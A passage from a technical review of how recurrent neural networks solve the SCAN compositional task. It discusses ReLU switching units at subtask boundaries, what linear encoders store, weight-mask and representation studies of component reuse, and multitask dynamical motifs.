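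When Liu and Wang held these inhibitory units at zero, performance fell to chance and the angle between the subspaces shrank. This is causal evidence that these units do the gating. The change in angle was significant only in networks where inhibition subtracted from a unit's input, not in those where it scaled the response down. The relation between circuit and geometry therefore depends on which form of biological inhibition the modellers chose.

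Memory and gating were less separate than the division into two modules suggests. Liu and Wang cut the connections between the modules and let the networks run without input. In 42 of the 52 networks that switched quickly, the first module, which they had trained to store the rule, could no longer hold either rule without activity from the module that used it.

Liu and Wang, like Brenner and Koppe, found that a remembered rule redirects the processing of later inputs, but the gating mechanisms in the two studies differ. In Liu and Wang's networks, the gate is a population of units that keeps acting on other units. These networks also include smooth nonlinear responses, so their activity doesn't divide exactly into linear regions.

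### How these results relate to SCAN

The SCAN decoder may also integrate during a subtask and open a gate at the boundary. Brenner and Koppe's results are consistent with this, since a linear encoder, which can only add up contributions from the words, is sometimes enough. However, they did not measure whether some regions handle integration and others gating for SCAN, as they did for the addition problem. Their proof doesn't cover SCAN either, so the evidence that linear networks can't solve it is experimental.

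The tasks also differ in what opens the gate, which is a mark in the input in the addition problem and a cue in context-dependent integration. The SCAN decoder has no such input, so its own state has to trigger each switch. A slow drift like the one in the addition networks could in principle do this by carrying a ReLU unit past zero after the right number of actions. In the 48-action example, the unit would have to reach zero after 24 actions. For a shorter first subtask, the encoder would have to start the unit closer to zero. The addition results don't test this hypothesis about SCAN.

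SCAN also requires an output at every step, while the addition and cue tasks require one answer at the end. It is closer to the task of repeating a sequence of symbols after a variable delay. Successful AL-RNNs stayed in one region during the delay, which fits the idea of linear storage. During recall they moved through several regions, in an order that depended on the symbols. Brenner and Koppe could identify the symbol from the bitcodes alone about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The switches therefore carried part of the content as well as controlling when the network used it. If the SCAN decoder works like this, its regions may not divide neatly into those for storage and those for gating.

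Other kinds of recurrent network may not keep stored items in separate linear subspaces. For example, Csordás and colleagues found that GRUs can use magnitude codes instead.

A direct test on SCAN would be to compare the regions of state space the decoder occupies at subtask boundaries with those it occupies between them, and to check whether slow modes persist in both. One could also keep a switching unit from changing sign and check whether the next subtask fails to begin.

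## Sign changes that mark subtask boundaries in SCAN

Brenner and Koppe studied SCAN in the same way as the simpler tasks, by varying the number of ReLU units and recording when those units change sign. In one decoder with only four ReLU units, the signs change around when one subtask ends and the next begins. They describe these changes as the trigger for the next subtask, but their evidence comes from recordings, and they report no experiment in which they changed a sign themselves. Their accuracy scores are firmer evidence about whether the nonlinearity has to be in the encoder or the decoder.

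### Which half of the network needs ReLU units

The decoder runs freely from its starting state $g_0$, which is the encoder's final state. In work on dynamical systems, running freely usually means receiving no input at all, which reduces the update to

$$g_t = F_b\, g_{t-1} + h.$$

Everything the decoder does then depends on $g_0$ and its own weights. On the random split, Brenner and Koppe varied the number of ReLU units separately in the two 128-unit halves.

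| ReLU units in the encoder | ReLU units in the decoder | Test commands fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20–30% |
| 32 | 32 | over 99.9% |
| 128 | 128 | about 96% on average |
| 0 | 64 | up to 99% |
| 128 | 4 | over 99% |
| Any number | 0 | below 80% |

The best score means at most four errors in 4,182 test commands. Networks with only one or four ReLU units in each half did better than linear ones but still failed often.

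Accuracy dipped to 96% for fully nonlinear networks because their scores varied much more between training runs, though the best of them were nearly perfect. Training and test accuracy rose and fell together, so overfitting doesn't explain the weaker runs. As on the addition problem, training seems to find a good solution less reliably when every unit is nonlinear.

A short argument about the first action explains why the all-linear networks fail on SCAN, which Brenner and Koppe's proof for the addition problem doesn't cover. In a network with no ReLU units, the first score for WALK minus the first score for JUMP is a sum of separate contributions from the words. For a three-word command, call these contributions $p$, $q$ and $r$, with any constant included in $q$.

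| Command | First action | What the network needs |
|---|---|---|
| walk and jump | WALK | $p_{\text{walk}} + q_{\text{and}} + r_{\text{jump}} > 0$ |
| walk after jump | JUMP | $p_{\text{walk}} + q_{\text{after}} + r_{\text{jump}} < 0$ |
| jump and walk | JUMP | $p_{\text{jump}} + q_{\text{and}} + r_{\text{walk}} < 0$ |
| jump after walk | WALK | $p_{\text{jump}} + q_{\text{after}} + r_{\text{walk}} > 0$ |

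The first two rows require $q_{\text{and}} > q_{\text{after}}$, and the last two require the opposite, so at least one of the four answers must be wrong, however many linear units the network has. The word "after" has to change which verb determines the first action, and a sum can't do that. By this argument alone, the network could still get three of the four answers right, so the observed 20% to 30% must also reflect other difficulties, such as getting all the later actions right.

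A ReLU unit in either half could resolve this conflict, but only the decoder seems to need one, although a linear decoder is possible in principle. If six directions in a plane represented the six actions, two numbers could store one action, and fewer than 100 linear units could hold a queue of 48 actions. Each update would move the queue forward by one place, and the readout would score the action at the front. When the queue was empty, a constant score for the end marker would be the highest.

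Such a decoder could reproduce any SCAN output, but the encoder would have to encode the whole sequence of up to 48 actions before decoding started. It has at most nine updates to do this, and a final "thrice" may require it to add 16 actions in a single update. The 80% ceiling therefore shows that training didn't find such a solution with 128 units, but linear decoders may still be able to carry out commands.

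### How a linear encoder stores a command

The success of linear encoders allows a more exact comparison with the role scheme of Soulos and colleagues, because we can write down what such an encoder stores. With no ReLU units, it applies the same matrix $F$ at every word. Let $c_w$ be the vector for word $w$, and suppose for simplicity that the bias and the starting state are zero. For "jump left twice", the hidden state develops as follows:

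$$z_1 = c_{\text{jump}}$$

$$z_2 = F c_{\text{jump}} + c_{\text{left}}$$

$$z_3 = F^2 c_{\text{jump}} + F c_{\text{left}} + c_{\text{twice}}$$

Every new word multiplies everything already in the state by $F$ once more. For a command of $T$ words, the final state is

$$z_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} F^k c_{w_{T-k}},$$

where $k$ is the number of words that follow the word in question. A bias $h$ and a starting state $z_0$ don't alter this form. They only replace each $c_w$ with $c_w + h + (F - I)z_0$ and add $z_0$ to the total.

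This is a sum of word-role pairs under the right-to-left scheme, in which a word's role is its distance from the end of the command. A tensor product with these roles reproduces the encoder's vector exactly, so its substitution accuracy must equal the network's own accuracy, which can be as high as 99%. The same scheme had a substitution accuracy of only 6.96% for the GRU that Soulos and colleagues analysed, although that GRU also solved the random split (98.47%).

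Two networks can therefore solve SCAN with different codes. The roles that Soulos and colleagues extracted describe one GRU, and the task alone doesn't determine them. Csordás and colleagues found something similar on a simpler task, where gated networks of different sizes learned to store the same sequences in different ways.

The derivation also means that a good fit is uninformative for a linear encoder, because the formula holds for any weights, including random ones before training. An edit that replaces one word with another is equally uninformative, because it produces exactly the vector that the encoder would compute for the new command. Soulos and colleagues counted the success of their approximation as a finding because it could have failed. That reasoning still holds for the GRU, where a good fit isn't guaranteed.

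The GRU's scheme always gives the last word before "after" the same role, whereas a linear encoder gives it a role that depends on the length of the phrase that follows.

| Command | Words after "twice" |
|---|---|
| jump left twice | 0 |
| jump left twice after walk | 2 |
| jump left twice after walk left | 3 |
| jump left twice after walk around right | 4 |
| jump left twice after walk around right thrice | 5 |

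A decoder that starts from this code has to find the conjunction before it can tell which words belong together. A nonlinear encoder can do some of this parsing in advance, which may be why Brenner and Koppe obtained 99% with four ReLU units in the decoder when the encoder was fully nonlinear, and with 64 when it was linear.

Storage is unlikely to be the difficulty. SCAN has 13 words and at most nine positions, which makes 117 combinations of word and position, so 128 linear units could in principle give each combination its own unit. The actual arrangement is less tidy because the memory penalty pushes units toward perfect integration. A word contributes the same amount to a perfectly integrating unit at any distance, so the unit has the same value for "walk after jump" as for "jump after walk". The network must therefore encode word order mainly in the 64 units that the penalty doesn't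 cover, or in small departures from perfect integration.

### Why thousands of starting regions show little modularity

In the 2025 version of their paper, Brenner and Koppe examined how a linear encoder and a decoder with 64 ReLU units work together. The starting states for the 4,182 test commands fell into 4,054 different linear regions of the decoder. They concluded that training arranges the encoder's vectors so that the decoder can use its nonlinearity, and described the regions as modular and sensitive to syntax.

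The number is weak evidence that training organised the vectors, because almost any varied set of vectors would give nearly every command its own region. With 64 ReLU units there are $2^{64}$ regions, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. If each of the 4,182 commands got 64 random signs, the chance that even one pair shared a region would be less than one in a trillion.

The small amount of sharing is more unusual. There are 128 fewer regions than commands. If commands landed at random in $N$ equally likely regions, the expected shortfall would be about

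$$\frac{4182^2}{2N},$$

and a shortfall of 128 gives $N \approx 68{,}000$, or about $2^{16}$. The 64 signs thus distinguish commands about as well as 16 independent coin tosses would. Many of the signs must be related to each other or nearly constant, which is some evidence of structure, but it doesn't reveal whether that structure has anything to do with syntax.

In a modular network, commands with a part in common, such as all those that begin with "jump around left", should share a region instead of each having its own, or at least share the signs of certain units. The number of regions does not show whether they do. One could measure this sharing by changing a single word in a command and checking which signs stay the same.

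By the same rough estimate, only about a quarter of the test commands start in a region where any training command starts, but the decoder gets up to 99% of the test commands right. It therefore can't need separate training on the rule for each starting region. The rules of different regions are closely related, because changing the sign of one unit only adds or removes the effect of that unit's outgoing connections, so what the decoder learns in one region carries over to neighbouring regions. For a decoder with this many ReLU units, individual signs are probably a better guide to the computation than whole regions.

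### Starting regions in a decoder with four ReLU units

The decoder with four ReLU units is easier to study because all 20,910 commands have to share 16 regions. With an encoder of 128 ReLU units, it got more than 99% of the test commands right.

Brenner and Koppe first recorded where the decoder starts. Most starting states that lead to short action sequences are in the four regions where units 1 and 2 are both negative (bitcodes 0000, 0001, 0010 and 0011). Commands with longer and more complex outputs consistently start elsewhere. Among those, commands with "and" and commands with "after" do not share any starting regions.

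Given the argument about the first action, we would expect a separation by conjunction. If "and" commands and "after" commands start under different linear rules, one rule can begin with the first phrase and the other with the second. However, this network's encoder is nonlinear and could already have put the phrases in order. If it does, it doesn't seem to discard the conjunction. "Walk around left and jump around left" and "jump around left after walk around left" require identical actions, so a state that encoded only the actions could be the same for both. The separate regions suggest that the decoder's starting state still reflects how the command was worded, at least for long commands. The GRU's code likewise has dedicated roles that mark the type of command.

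This result has two limits. First, only 102 SCAN commands have no conjunction, so the group of regions for short outputs must also contain many commands with "and" or "after". Brenner and Koppe report the clean separation only for the other group. Second, the starting region, like a successful probe, doesn't show that the decoder uses the difference.

The decoder is also simple only because the encoder does so much of the computation before the decoder starts. An encoder with 128 ReLU units has up to $2^{128}$ regions, and how it computes the decoder's starting state remains unexplained. In the network with a linear encoder, the encoder is easy to interpret, but the decoder has up to $2^{64}$ regions.

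### What the four units do at a boundary

In the 48-action example "walk around right thrice after jump around left thrice", unit 1 is negative as the first subtask nears its end and becomes positive just before the transition. Brenner and Koppe describe this sign change as triggering the next subtask.

Their description of the subtasks doesn't match this command. They list them as "look, turn left, walk", but the command has no "look", and its correct output also contains JUMP and RTURN. They may have taken the list from a different example. The slip matters because they never formally define a switch, and the 48 actions could contain very different numbers of them:

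| What counts as a switch | Switches in the example |
|---|---|
| The start of the second phrase | 1 |
| The start of each new repetition of a phrase | 5 |
| The start of each new pair of a turn and a movement | 23 |
| Every change of action | 47 |

Their list treats "turn left" as a separate subtask, which would fit the last definition. However, the body of the paper refers to "transitions between composite commands", and the example has only one marked transition. The reported averages also rule out the last definition. If nearly every step were a switch, the steps before and after switches would be nearly the same, and no unit could be mostly negative before a switch and mostly positive after it. The most plausible reading is that a boundary is the start of the second phrase, and "boundary" has that meaning here.

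The averages over all SCAN sequences show how often each unit was positive near a switch, relative to its average over all steps.

| Unit | Sign around the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 | Briefly positive much more often than usual |
| 2 | Mostly negative before, mostly positive after |
| 3 | Alternates, in step with the boundary |
| 4 | Mostly positive before, mostly negative after |

These patterns suggest that unit 1 may start the switch, units 2 and 4 may then keep the decoder following a new rule, and unit 3 may track time. But the decoder's output also changes in regular ways at a boundary, so a unit that merely tracks the output could show some of the same patterns.

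Averaging over all commands removes part of this problem, because every change from left to right has a counterpart from right to left, and every change of verb also has its reverse. A unit that tracked only direction or verb would therefore show no difference on average.

The difference between turning and moving doesn't cancel out. Of SCAN's 102 phrases, 88% begin with a turn but only 18% end with one, so turns are much more common just after a boundary than just before it. This could explain unit 3. In phrases such as "walk left twice" or "jump around left", turns and movements alternate, always starting with a turn and ending with a movement. A unit that is positive for turns and negative for movements would therefore alternate with the same timing relative to each boundary, even if it didn't help produce the boundary.

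Unit 1 is harder to explain this way. During the first 24 actions of the example, the output alternates between LTURN and JUMP, so a unit that tracked turns would change sign repeatedly instead of keeping the same sign until the boundary.

The main alternative explanation for units 2 and 4 is that they track elapsed time. A unit that drifts from negative to positive during every sequence would also be mostly negative before the boundary and mostly positive after it. But boundaries occur at very different times, since the first subtask can have any of ten lengths from 1 to 24 actions. A unit that always changed at the same step would show only a gradual change in the aligned averages. Comparing commands with short and long first subtasks would settle this, because unit 2's change of sign should move with the boundary if the unit responds to it.

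The 102 commands without a conjunction would allow another check using only recordings. During "jump around left thrice", unit 1 should stay negative throughout if it marks the start of a second phrase, but become positive after action 24, the final action, if it marks the end of any phrase.

All of these averages are over sequences and describe the units of one trained decoder. The error bars show how much its behaviour varies between commands, but not whether another network trained from different starting weights would develop a unit like unit 1.

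### Whether the sign change causes the switch

The description of unit 1 as a trigger is a causal claim. The press release from the Ernst Strüngmann Institute's *Efficient “horizon widening” for chatbots* (2026), where Brenner works, makes a similar claim about the nonlinear units in general, that they "act as flexible switches" between linear modes of processing. The architecture makes such an effect possible. Let $w_1$ be the column of $W$ with the outgoing connections of unit 1. At every step, unit 1 contributes

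$$w_1 \max(0,\, g_{1,t})$$

to the next state. While the unit is negative this is zero, as in the two-unit network, so a brief positive peak is like a short kick. It could move the state from the part that produces the first subtask to the part that produces the second. Units 2 and 4 stay changed for longer, so they could alter the rule for the rest of the sequence.

The timing is also consistent with unit 1 causing the new action. A unit that becomes positive at step 24 can first affect the other units at step 25, when RTURN is due. If unit 1 had changed only at step 25, its outgoing connections could not have caused that action.

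However, the sign change itself has little effect, because a unit only slightly above zero makes a tiny contribution. That contribution grows with the unit's value, which the bitcode doesn't record, so a unit could change sign at every boundary and still be too weak to have much effect.

The same recordings could also occur if unit 1 and the switch had a common cause, in which case unit 1 would reliably mark the switch without causing it. For example, a slow linear pattern could track progress through the first subtask and, on reaching a certain level, both push unit 1 above zero and raise the score for RTURN. Because the readout always selects the action with the highest score, a smooth change in the scores can produce an abrupt change of action without a ReLU unit.

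The accuracy scores don't exclude this possibility. Decoders without ReLU units stay below 80%, so the four units almost certainly do something useful, but they could do it at the start, for example by separating "and" from "after". Brenner and Koppe also trained the compared networks separately, so a network trained without ReLU units may have learned a different method.

To test the claim directly, an analyst would change the sign while the decoder runs. The readout may use the value of unit 1 as well, so the cleanest edit leaves that value alone and changes only the contribution $w_1 \max(0, g_{1,t})$ to the next state. The analyst could set it to zero around the boundary, or insert its usual value at an earlier step. For the 48-action example, the predictions are:

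| Edit | If unit 1 triggers the switch | If it only accompanies the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its contribution around action 24 | The decoder doesn't start RTURN WALK on time | No change |
| Insert the contribution after action 16 | RTURN WALK starts at action 17, for 40 actions in all | No change |

The result could also be mixed. If the switch depends on all four units, changing unit 1 alone might garble the output, and a clean switch would require changing them together. The analyst should therefore also edit units 2 and 4, separately and together, and compare the results with edits of the same size in other directions.

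The three accounts of how recurrent networks handle SCAN lead to different expectations about this experiment. Brenner and Koppe's account predicts the middle column of the table, though perhaps for several units instead of one. Soulos and colleagues don't specify the decoder's operations, so their account doesn't identify a trigger. But if this network uses a similar code, their account suggests that the decoder should carry out the second phrase in full after an early switch, because the starting state already contains that phrase's words, each in its own role. If the analyst has also replaced "walk" with "look" in the starting state, the switch should lead to RTURN LOOK.

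If networks join familiar pieces, as Lake and Baroni suggest, the time of the edit matters. The phrases "jump around left", "jump around left twice" and "jump around left thrice" end after 8, 16 and 24 actions, so an early switch at action 8 or 16 produces the output of an ordinary command. No phrase ends after ten actions of alternating LTURN and JUMP. A decoder with a general operation for moving on to the next phrase should be able to switch there too, but one that has only learned to join whole phrases might fail.

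A clean switch after ten actions would be strong evidence for a general operation. A breakdown would be harder to interpret, because the edit might put the decoder into a state that no real command produces. Removing the contribution at the normal boundary carries a similar risk, so it would help to confirm that the decoder then continues with a recognisable pattern, such as more repetitions of LTURN JUMP.

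The network's mistakes provide a weaker test that requires no edits. Its accuracy is above 99%, so it gets at most 41 test commands wrong, and in some of these the decoder may leave the first subtask too early or too late. If unit 1 drives the switch, it should change sign early or late by the same number of steps. If it changes sign at the correct time but the actions change at the wrong time, something else must be controlling the switch.

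## Whether the same parts are reused in different commands

A network that carries out both "jump twice" and "walk left twice" may use the same mechanism for "twice" in both, or a separate one for each. We can't tell which from scores on the random split, because its training set has enough examples of every phrase for a network to learn many copies of the same operation.

A recurrent network shares some things by design. For example, "twice" always enters the encoder as the same vector. The open question is whether the later steps do the same thing with that vector in every command. The three accounts lead to different expectations:

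- If networks join familiar pieces, as Lake and Baroni suggest, we should find many local copies. A network could have one mechanism for "around left" and another for "around right", and losing one would leave the other intact.
- In the account of Soulos and colleagues, each word has one filler vector, so the network has a single "jump". But "twice" has a different role in each half of a command, and the decoder could have separate machinery for each role.
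- In Brenner and Koppe's account, the decoder should follow the same linear rules whenever it carries out the same subtask.

### Finding the weights that a function needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched for local copies by working out which of a network's weights each function needs. Their method has four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
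2. Choose a function by selecting some of the training data, such as all commands without "jump".
3. Learn a mask, which keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Each weight $i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$, and the mask keeps the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i) = 1/(1 + e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9. Training changes these numbers to reduce the error on the selected data plus a penalty, $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, that favours removing weights.
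4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half.

The mask can only keep or remove a weight, because rescaling weights could make the network compute something new.

The first test used networks that add two separate pairs of numbers, with different input and output units for each pair. A network could use the same weights for both sums. When Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights that an LSTM needed for the first sum, it got 2% of the first sums right and 100% of the second, so it had learned addition separately for each pair. The method can also detect sharing. After they edited a feedforward network (one without recurrence) so that both pairs reached its hidden layers in the same form, the weights needed for the two sums overlapped almost completely in those layers.

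Their explanation is that to share an adder, the network must bring both pairs to it in the same format and send the results to different places. This is hard because ordinary weights can't easily move numbers without changing them.

Networks that either added or multiplied the same two numbers shared more weights between the two operations than the double-addition networks did, mostly near the input and output. Sharing therefore depended more on whether two functions had common inputs and outputs than on whether they performed the same operation. Both halves of a SCAN command use the same input and output units, so a SCAN network may share more weights between them than the double-addition result suggests.

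### Weight masks on SCAN

Csordás and colleagues trained two kinds of network on SCAN's random split. One was the two-layer LSTM that had done best overall for Lake and Baroni, but with smaller word vectors. The other was a Transformer, which relies on attention and has no recurrence. They did not test an AL-RNN or a GRU like the one Soulos and colleagues analysed.

For each systematic split, they then trained a mask on the training commands and tested the remaining network on the test commands. The full network had already learned every kind of command, so missing training examples couldn't explain a failure. If the network used the same parts for "jump" in every command, and likewise for "twice", a mask trained on "jump" and "walk twice" should keep both sets of parts, and the remaining network should still carry out "jump twice" correctly.

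For both architectures, accuracy on the test commands was much lower than with masks trained on the full problem. The masked networks still did better than networks trained only on the split's training commands, although Csordás and colleagues call this advantage marginal in one sentence and significant in another. In the LSTM's output layer, the add-jump mask removed almost half of the weights that lead to JUMP. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to recognise many separate patterns that require JUMP, and that its solution was probably not compositional.

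The output layer is a questionable place to look for reuse, however, because it has separate weights for each action by design. Suppose that every movement scores 2 if its verb is the current one, plus 1 if a movement is due, and that LTURN scores 2.5 throughout any phrase with "left". This rule is the same for all verbs, and it handles "jump left" correctly:

| Next action due | JUMP, full network | JUMP, masked network | LTURN |
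|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Movement | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

The network outputs JUMP for a lone "jump" even without the extra 1, because JUMP still scores 2 and the other movements score at most 1. A mask trained on the add-jump commands can therefore remove that weight, and the masked network then never outputs JUMP for "jump left". A network with one rule for all verbs could fail the test in this way.

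The SCAN result is good evidence that some weights matter only for some combinations, but weaker evidence that the network has separate copies of whole operations. It is also consistent with the word exchanges of Soulos and colleagues, which would work even if the decoder used different weights to read "jump" in each role.

### Splitting the hidden state into position and word

Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend*, compared hidden states instead of weights. They wrote each encoder state as a sum of three parts:

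$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_x + \Delta h_t.$$

- $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$ over all commands.
- $\chi_x$ belongs to the word $x$ at that position. It is the average of $h_t - \mu_t$ over all occurrences of the word.
- $\Delta h_t$ is whatever remains.

If the remainder is small, a word contributes nearly the same vector wherever it occurs. Aitken and colleagues tested this on an extended version of SCAN, made by joining phrases into commands of 15 to 20 words. They used a recurrent network with attention and a version that replaced recurrence with a code for each position. Both got at least 98% of the output words right.

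Subtracting the position part removed 90% of the variance among states for the same word in the recurrent network and 95% in the other network. The output weights for RUN also matched the part for "run" better than the part for any other word. So for the verbs, these networks have something close to a dictionary with one entry per word.

Recurrence changes how the encoder represents "twice". The network without recurrence encodes "twice" the same way whatever word comes before it. This encoding lowers the decoder's attention to "twice" itself, so the decoder attends to the preceding word and produces that verb's action again. In the recurrent network, the states after "twice" form three clusters according to the preceding word. Each cluster lies close to the states for that word, so the encoder represents "run twice" much like "run run".

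The recurrent network has no single vector for "twice", but it could still have a single operation that copies the previous verb. Comparing vectors alone would miss this kind of reuse. The extended task is also close to word-for-word translation, so copying is easier than in "jump around left twice", where the network has to repeat eight actions.

These findings don't carry over to networks without attention. Aitken and colleagues trained one on a simpler translation task and found a large remainder, because each state also had to carry information about earlier words, so they left such networks out of their SCAN analysis. The networks of Soulos and colleagues and of Brenner and Koppe also lack attention.

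### Supervised attention

Training can also push a network towards reuse. Baan, Leible and colleagues (2019), in *On the Realization of Compositionality in Neural Networks*, compared GRUs with identical architectures on a lookup task. Each of eight tables converts every three-digit binary string into another, and a command names a string and two tables to apply in turn. Half of the networks received attentive guidance, an extra training signal that penalises attention to the wrong part of the command:

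$$L = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i} a_{i,t} \log \hat{a}_{i,t}.$$

Here $\hat{a}_{i,t}$ is the network's attention to input item $i$ at output step $t$, and $a_{i,t}$ is 1 for the correct item and 0 for the others. On pairs of tables that were not in the training data, the guided networks scored 100% and the ordinary ones scored between 16% and 25%.

Baan and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to identify the current table from the network's activity and looked for the smallest group of units that was nearly as informative as all of them.

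| Source of activity | Ordinary networks | Guided networks |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder's hidden state | 93% from 35 units | 98% from 2 units |
| Decoder's update gates | 51% from 52 units | 96% from 22 units |

The size of these groups is evidence about reuse. A group of 35 units has room for a separate direction for each of the 16 combinations of a table and a place in the command, but a group of two does not. A linear classifier can succeed with two units only if the states for a table lie close together whether the table comes first or second, so the network must use the same code in both places. In the ordinary networks, even all the decoder's update gates together identified the table only 53% of the time, which suggests that these decoders did not treat the two tables as separate steps.

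Specialised components were not enough by themselves; they also had to learn to work together. Baan and colleagues moved components from guided networks into ordinary ones, froze them and retrained the rest without guidance, but accuracy on the hardest test did not improve significantly. Putting an ordinary encoder into a guided network reduced accuracy on that test from 82% to 17%, even though the rest of the network still received guidance.

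### Separation built into the architecture

Attentive guidance requires someone to label the correct item at every step. Korrel, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Transcoding compositionally*, removed this requirement by adding a recurrent module between the encoder and decoder. At each step, the module selects one word and passes that word's input vector to the decoder, instead of an encoder state that includes information from other words. The decoder also starts from the same vector for every command, so the only representation of "jump" it receives is the word's input vector, which is the same in every command.

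This network solved every version of the lookup task perfectly. On SCAN, when trained without any "around right" commands, it carried out 36.23% of the "jump around right" commands correctly, compared with 0.26% for an LSTM with ordinary attention. Most of its errors occurred because it reused "around" with a left turn included. During training, "around" had occurred only with "left", and the module often selected "around" when the decoder had to choose a direction. The decoder then produced LTURN.

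Korrel and colleagues also proposed a behavioural sign of reuse. In the training set, they changed the correct answer for "jump around right" from four repetitions to two. A network with one rule for "around right" should give the regular four repetitions at first and memorise the exception later. Both networks did this to some extent, but the ordinary one needed many more regular examples with "look" to do it as often as the other.

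### Motifs shared between tasks

Neuroscientists have studied reuse in networks that learn several tasks at once. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained recurrent networks on up to 15 tasks of the kind researchers give to people and animals, in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, holds it during a delay and responds in the same direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction. A rule input indicates the current task throughout each trial.

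A dynamical motif is a pattern of activity, organised around fixed points, that carries out one computation. To remember a direction, for example, the networks used a ring of fixed points with a place for each direction. To find out whether two tasks used the same ring, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the two rule inputs,

$$u(\alpha) = (1 - \alpha)\, u_1 + \alpha\, u_2,$$

and traced the fixed points as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1. The ring moved smoothly from its place in one memory task to its place in the other, so they counted it as shared. A sudden jump would be harder to interpret, because another path between the two inputs might still connect the motifs.

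Setting the group of units for "anti" responses to zero damaged the tasks that require those responses but hardly changed the fixed points in MemoryPro. This is causal evidence that tasks with a common computation depend on the same units.

Driscoll and colleagues also tested whether networks could reuse old motifs for a new task. They trained networks on MemoryPro and on DelayAnti, which requires an opposite response without a memory period. They froze all the existing weights and trained only a new rule input for MemoryAnti. These networks learned MemoryAnti about as fast as networks that had practised all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not practised an "anti" task learned it more slowly or not at all. Some of them still found a new "anti" motif through the rule input alone, so freezing the weights doesn't limit a network to its old motifs.

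Networks almost ten times larger and without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of units does not seem to explain the sharing. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that motifs are shared because the tasks have structure in common.

### Eleven tasks and a small number of ReLU units

Brenner and Koppe trained AL-RNNs on 11 tasks adapted from this set. Without ReLU units, the networks solved only two. A linear network can learn a "pro" task or its "anti" version but not both, for the same reason that it can't reverse evidence after a cue. A single ReLU unit improved nearly all the tasks, and its sign separated "pro" from "anti" in several pairs at once. How many ReLU units worked best depended on the amount of data:

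| Examples per task | ReLU units in the best networks |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1 to 8 |
| 50 | 4 to 16 |
| 500 | All 64, with 2 to 8 still competitive |

Brenner and Koppe attribute the advantage with little data to reuse. To measure it, they recorded how often the network occupied each linear region during each task, and compared these distributions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two tasks with distributions $p$ and $q$ over regions $b$, it is

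$$\frac{1}{2} \sum_b p_b \log_2 \frac{p_b}{m_b} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_b q_b \log_2 \frac{q_b}{m_b}, \qquad m_b = \frac{p_b + q_b}{2}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 if two tasks use the same regions equally often and 1 if they have no region in common. With two or four ReLU units, the "pro" tasks shared regions with each other, and so did the "anti" tasks. With 64 units, almost all the overlap disappeared.

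The number of available regions partly explains this pattern. One ReLU unit gives only two regions, so 11 tasks have to share them. With 64 units, two tasks can have much in common without sharing a region. If they always produce the same signs in 63 units and opposite signs in the last, they have no region in common and a divergence of 1, although their linear rules differ only in the outgoing connections of one unit. Driscoll and colleagues found shared fixed points in networks whose units were all nonlinear, so tasks in Brenner and Koppe's networks with 64 ReLU units may also share more than a comparison of their regions shows.

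The accuracy scores don't establish that reuse causes the advantage either. A network with few ReLU units is less flexible, which could keep it from overfitting 20 examples even if it learned only one task. Training the same networks on one task at a time would show how much of the advantage depends on learning several tasks together.

### Separating what to do from how to do it

Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, built reuse into the network from the start. They divided six similar tasks into stages, such as receiving a stimulus or responding. A "what" system, which knows the current task, estimates the probability $p_t(z)$ that the trial is in stage $z$. A recurrent "how" system then combines its recurrent weights accordingly:

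$$W_t = \sum_z p_t(z)\, U_z V_z^\top.$$

Each product $U_z V_z^\top$ is a low-rank matrix, so it reads from and writes to only a few directions of the hidden state. All tasks that share a stage use the same matrix for that stage.

Shan and colleagues trained this network on three tasks that together contained every stage of MemoryAnti. They then froze the "how" system and let the "what" system learn the new sequence of stages. The network reached about 83% accuracy within 40 trials. Three comparison methods reached 53% to 64% after 512 trials, although training could change all of their weights.

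To produce this result, a network needs both reusable matrices and a reliable way to select the right one. Shan and colleagues also tested the design from Julia Costacurta and colleagues' paper *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation*, in which a second recurrent network learns to scale similar low-rank matrices. When this design learned the six tasks one after another, it quickly forgot the earlier ones.

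Dividing a model into separate stages can also prevent sharing. Shan and colleagues' model has separate stages for responding towards a remembered direction and away from it, so the two responses use different weights. Driscoll and colleagues' networks used the same ring for both responses.

### Conditions that favour reuse

Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition separately for each of two sums, while Driscoll and colleagues' networks shared motifs across tasks even when they had more units than they needed. Common inputs and outputs probably explain much of the difference. Driscoll and colleagues' cognitive tasks all used the same stimulus and response units, while the two sums had separate inputs and outputs. SCAN is closer to the cognitive tasks in this respect, but it has no rule input that stays on, so its decoder has to store which operation it is carrying out.

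Among the other conditions, having few ReLU units makes it hard for a network to avoid sharing regions. Attentive guidance and built-in separation give the network information about what the parts are, or at least that there are parts, so they show that recurrent networks can reuse parts but not that they do so without help. Scarce data seems to make sharing more useful, but none of these experiments shows that scarce data makes a given network share more.

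For an ordinary recurrent network trained on SCAN without attention, the only direct test of reuse is the mask experiment, which could be made fairer. An analyst could train a mask on commands in which "twice" occurs only in the first half but "thrice" occurs in both, then test it on commands with "twice" in the second half. The training commands would include every action in many settings, and "thrice" would exercise the weights that direct a repetition to the second half. If accuracy still fell sharply, the network would very likely have separate weights for "twice" in each half.

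## Whether the findings extend to commands composed in new ways

Brenner and Koppe, like Soulos and colleagues, analysed networks trained on the random split, where most test commands are new only because they pair two phrases that didn't appear together in training. This limits what their findings can explain. A decoder unit that changes sign at the boundary between two phrases could account for success on these new pairs, but not for a network's ability to carry out "jump twice" when "jump" appeared in training only on its own, because "jump twice" has no boundary between phrases.

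### What joining phrases can explain

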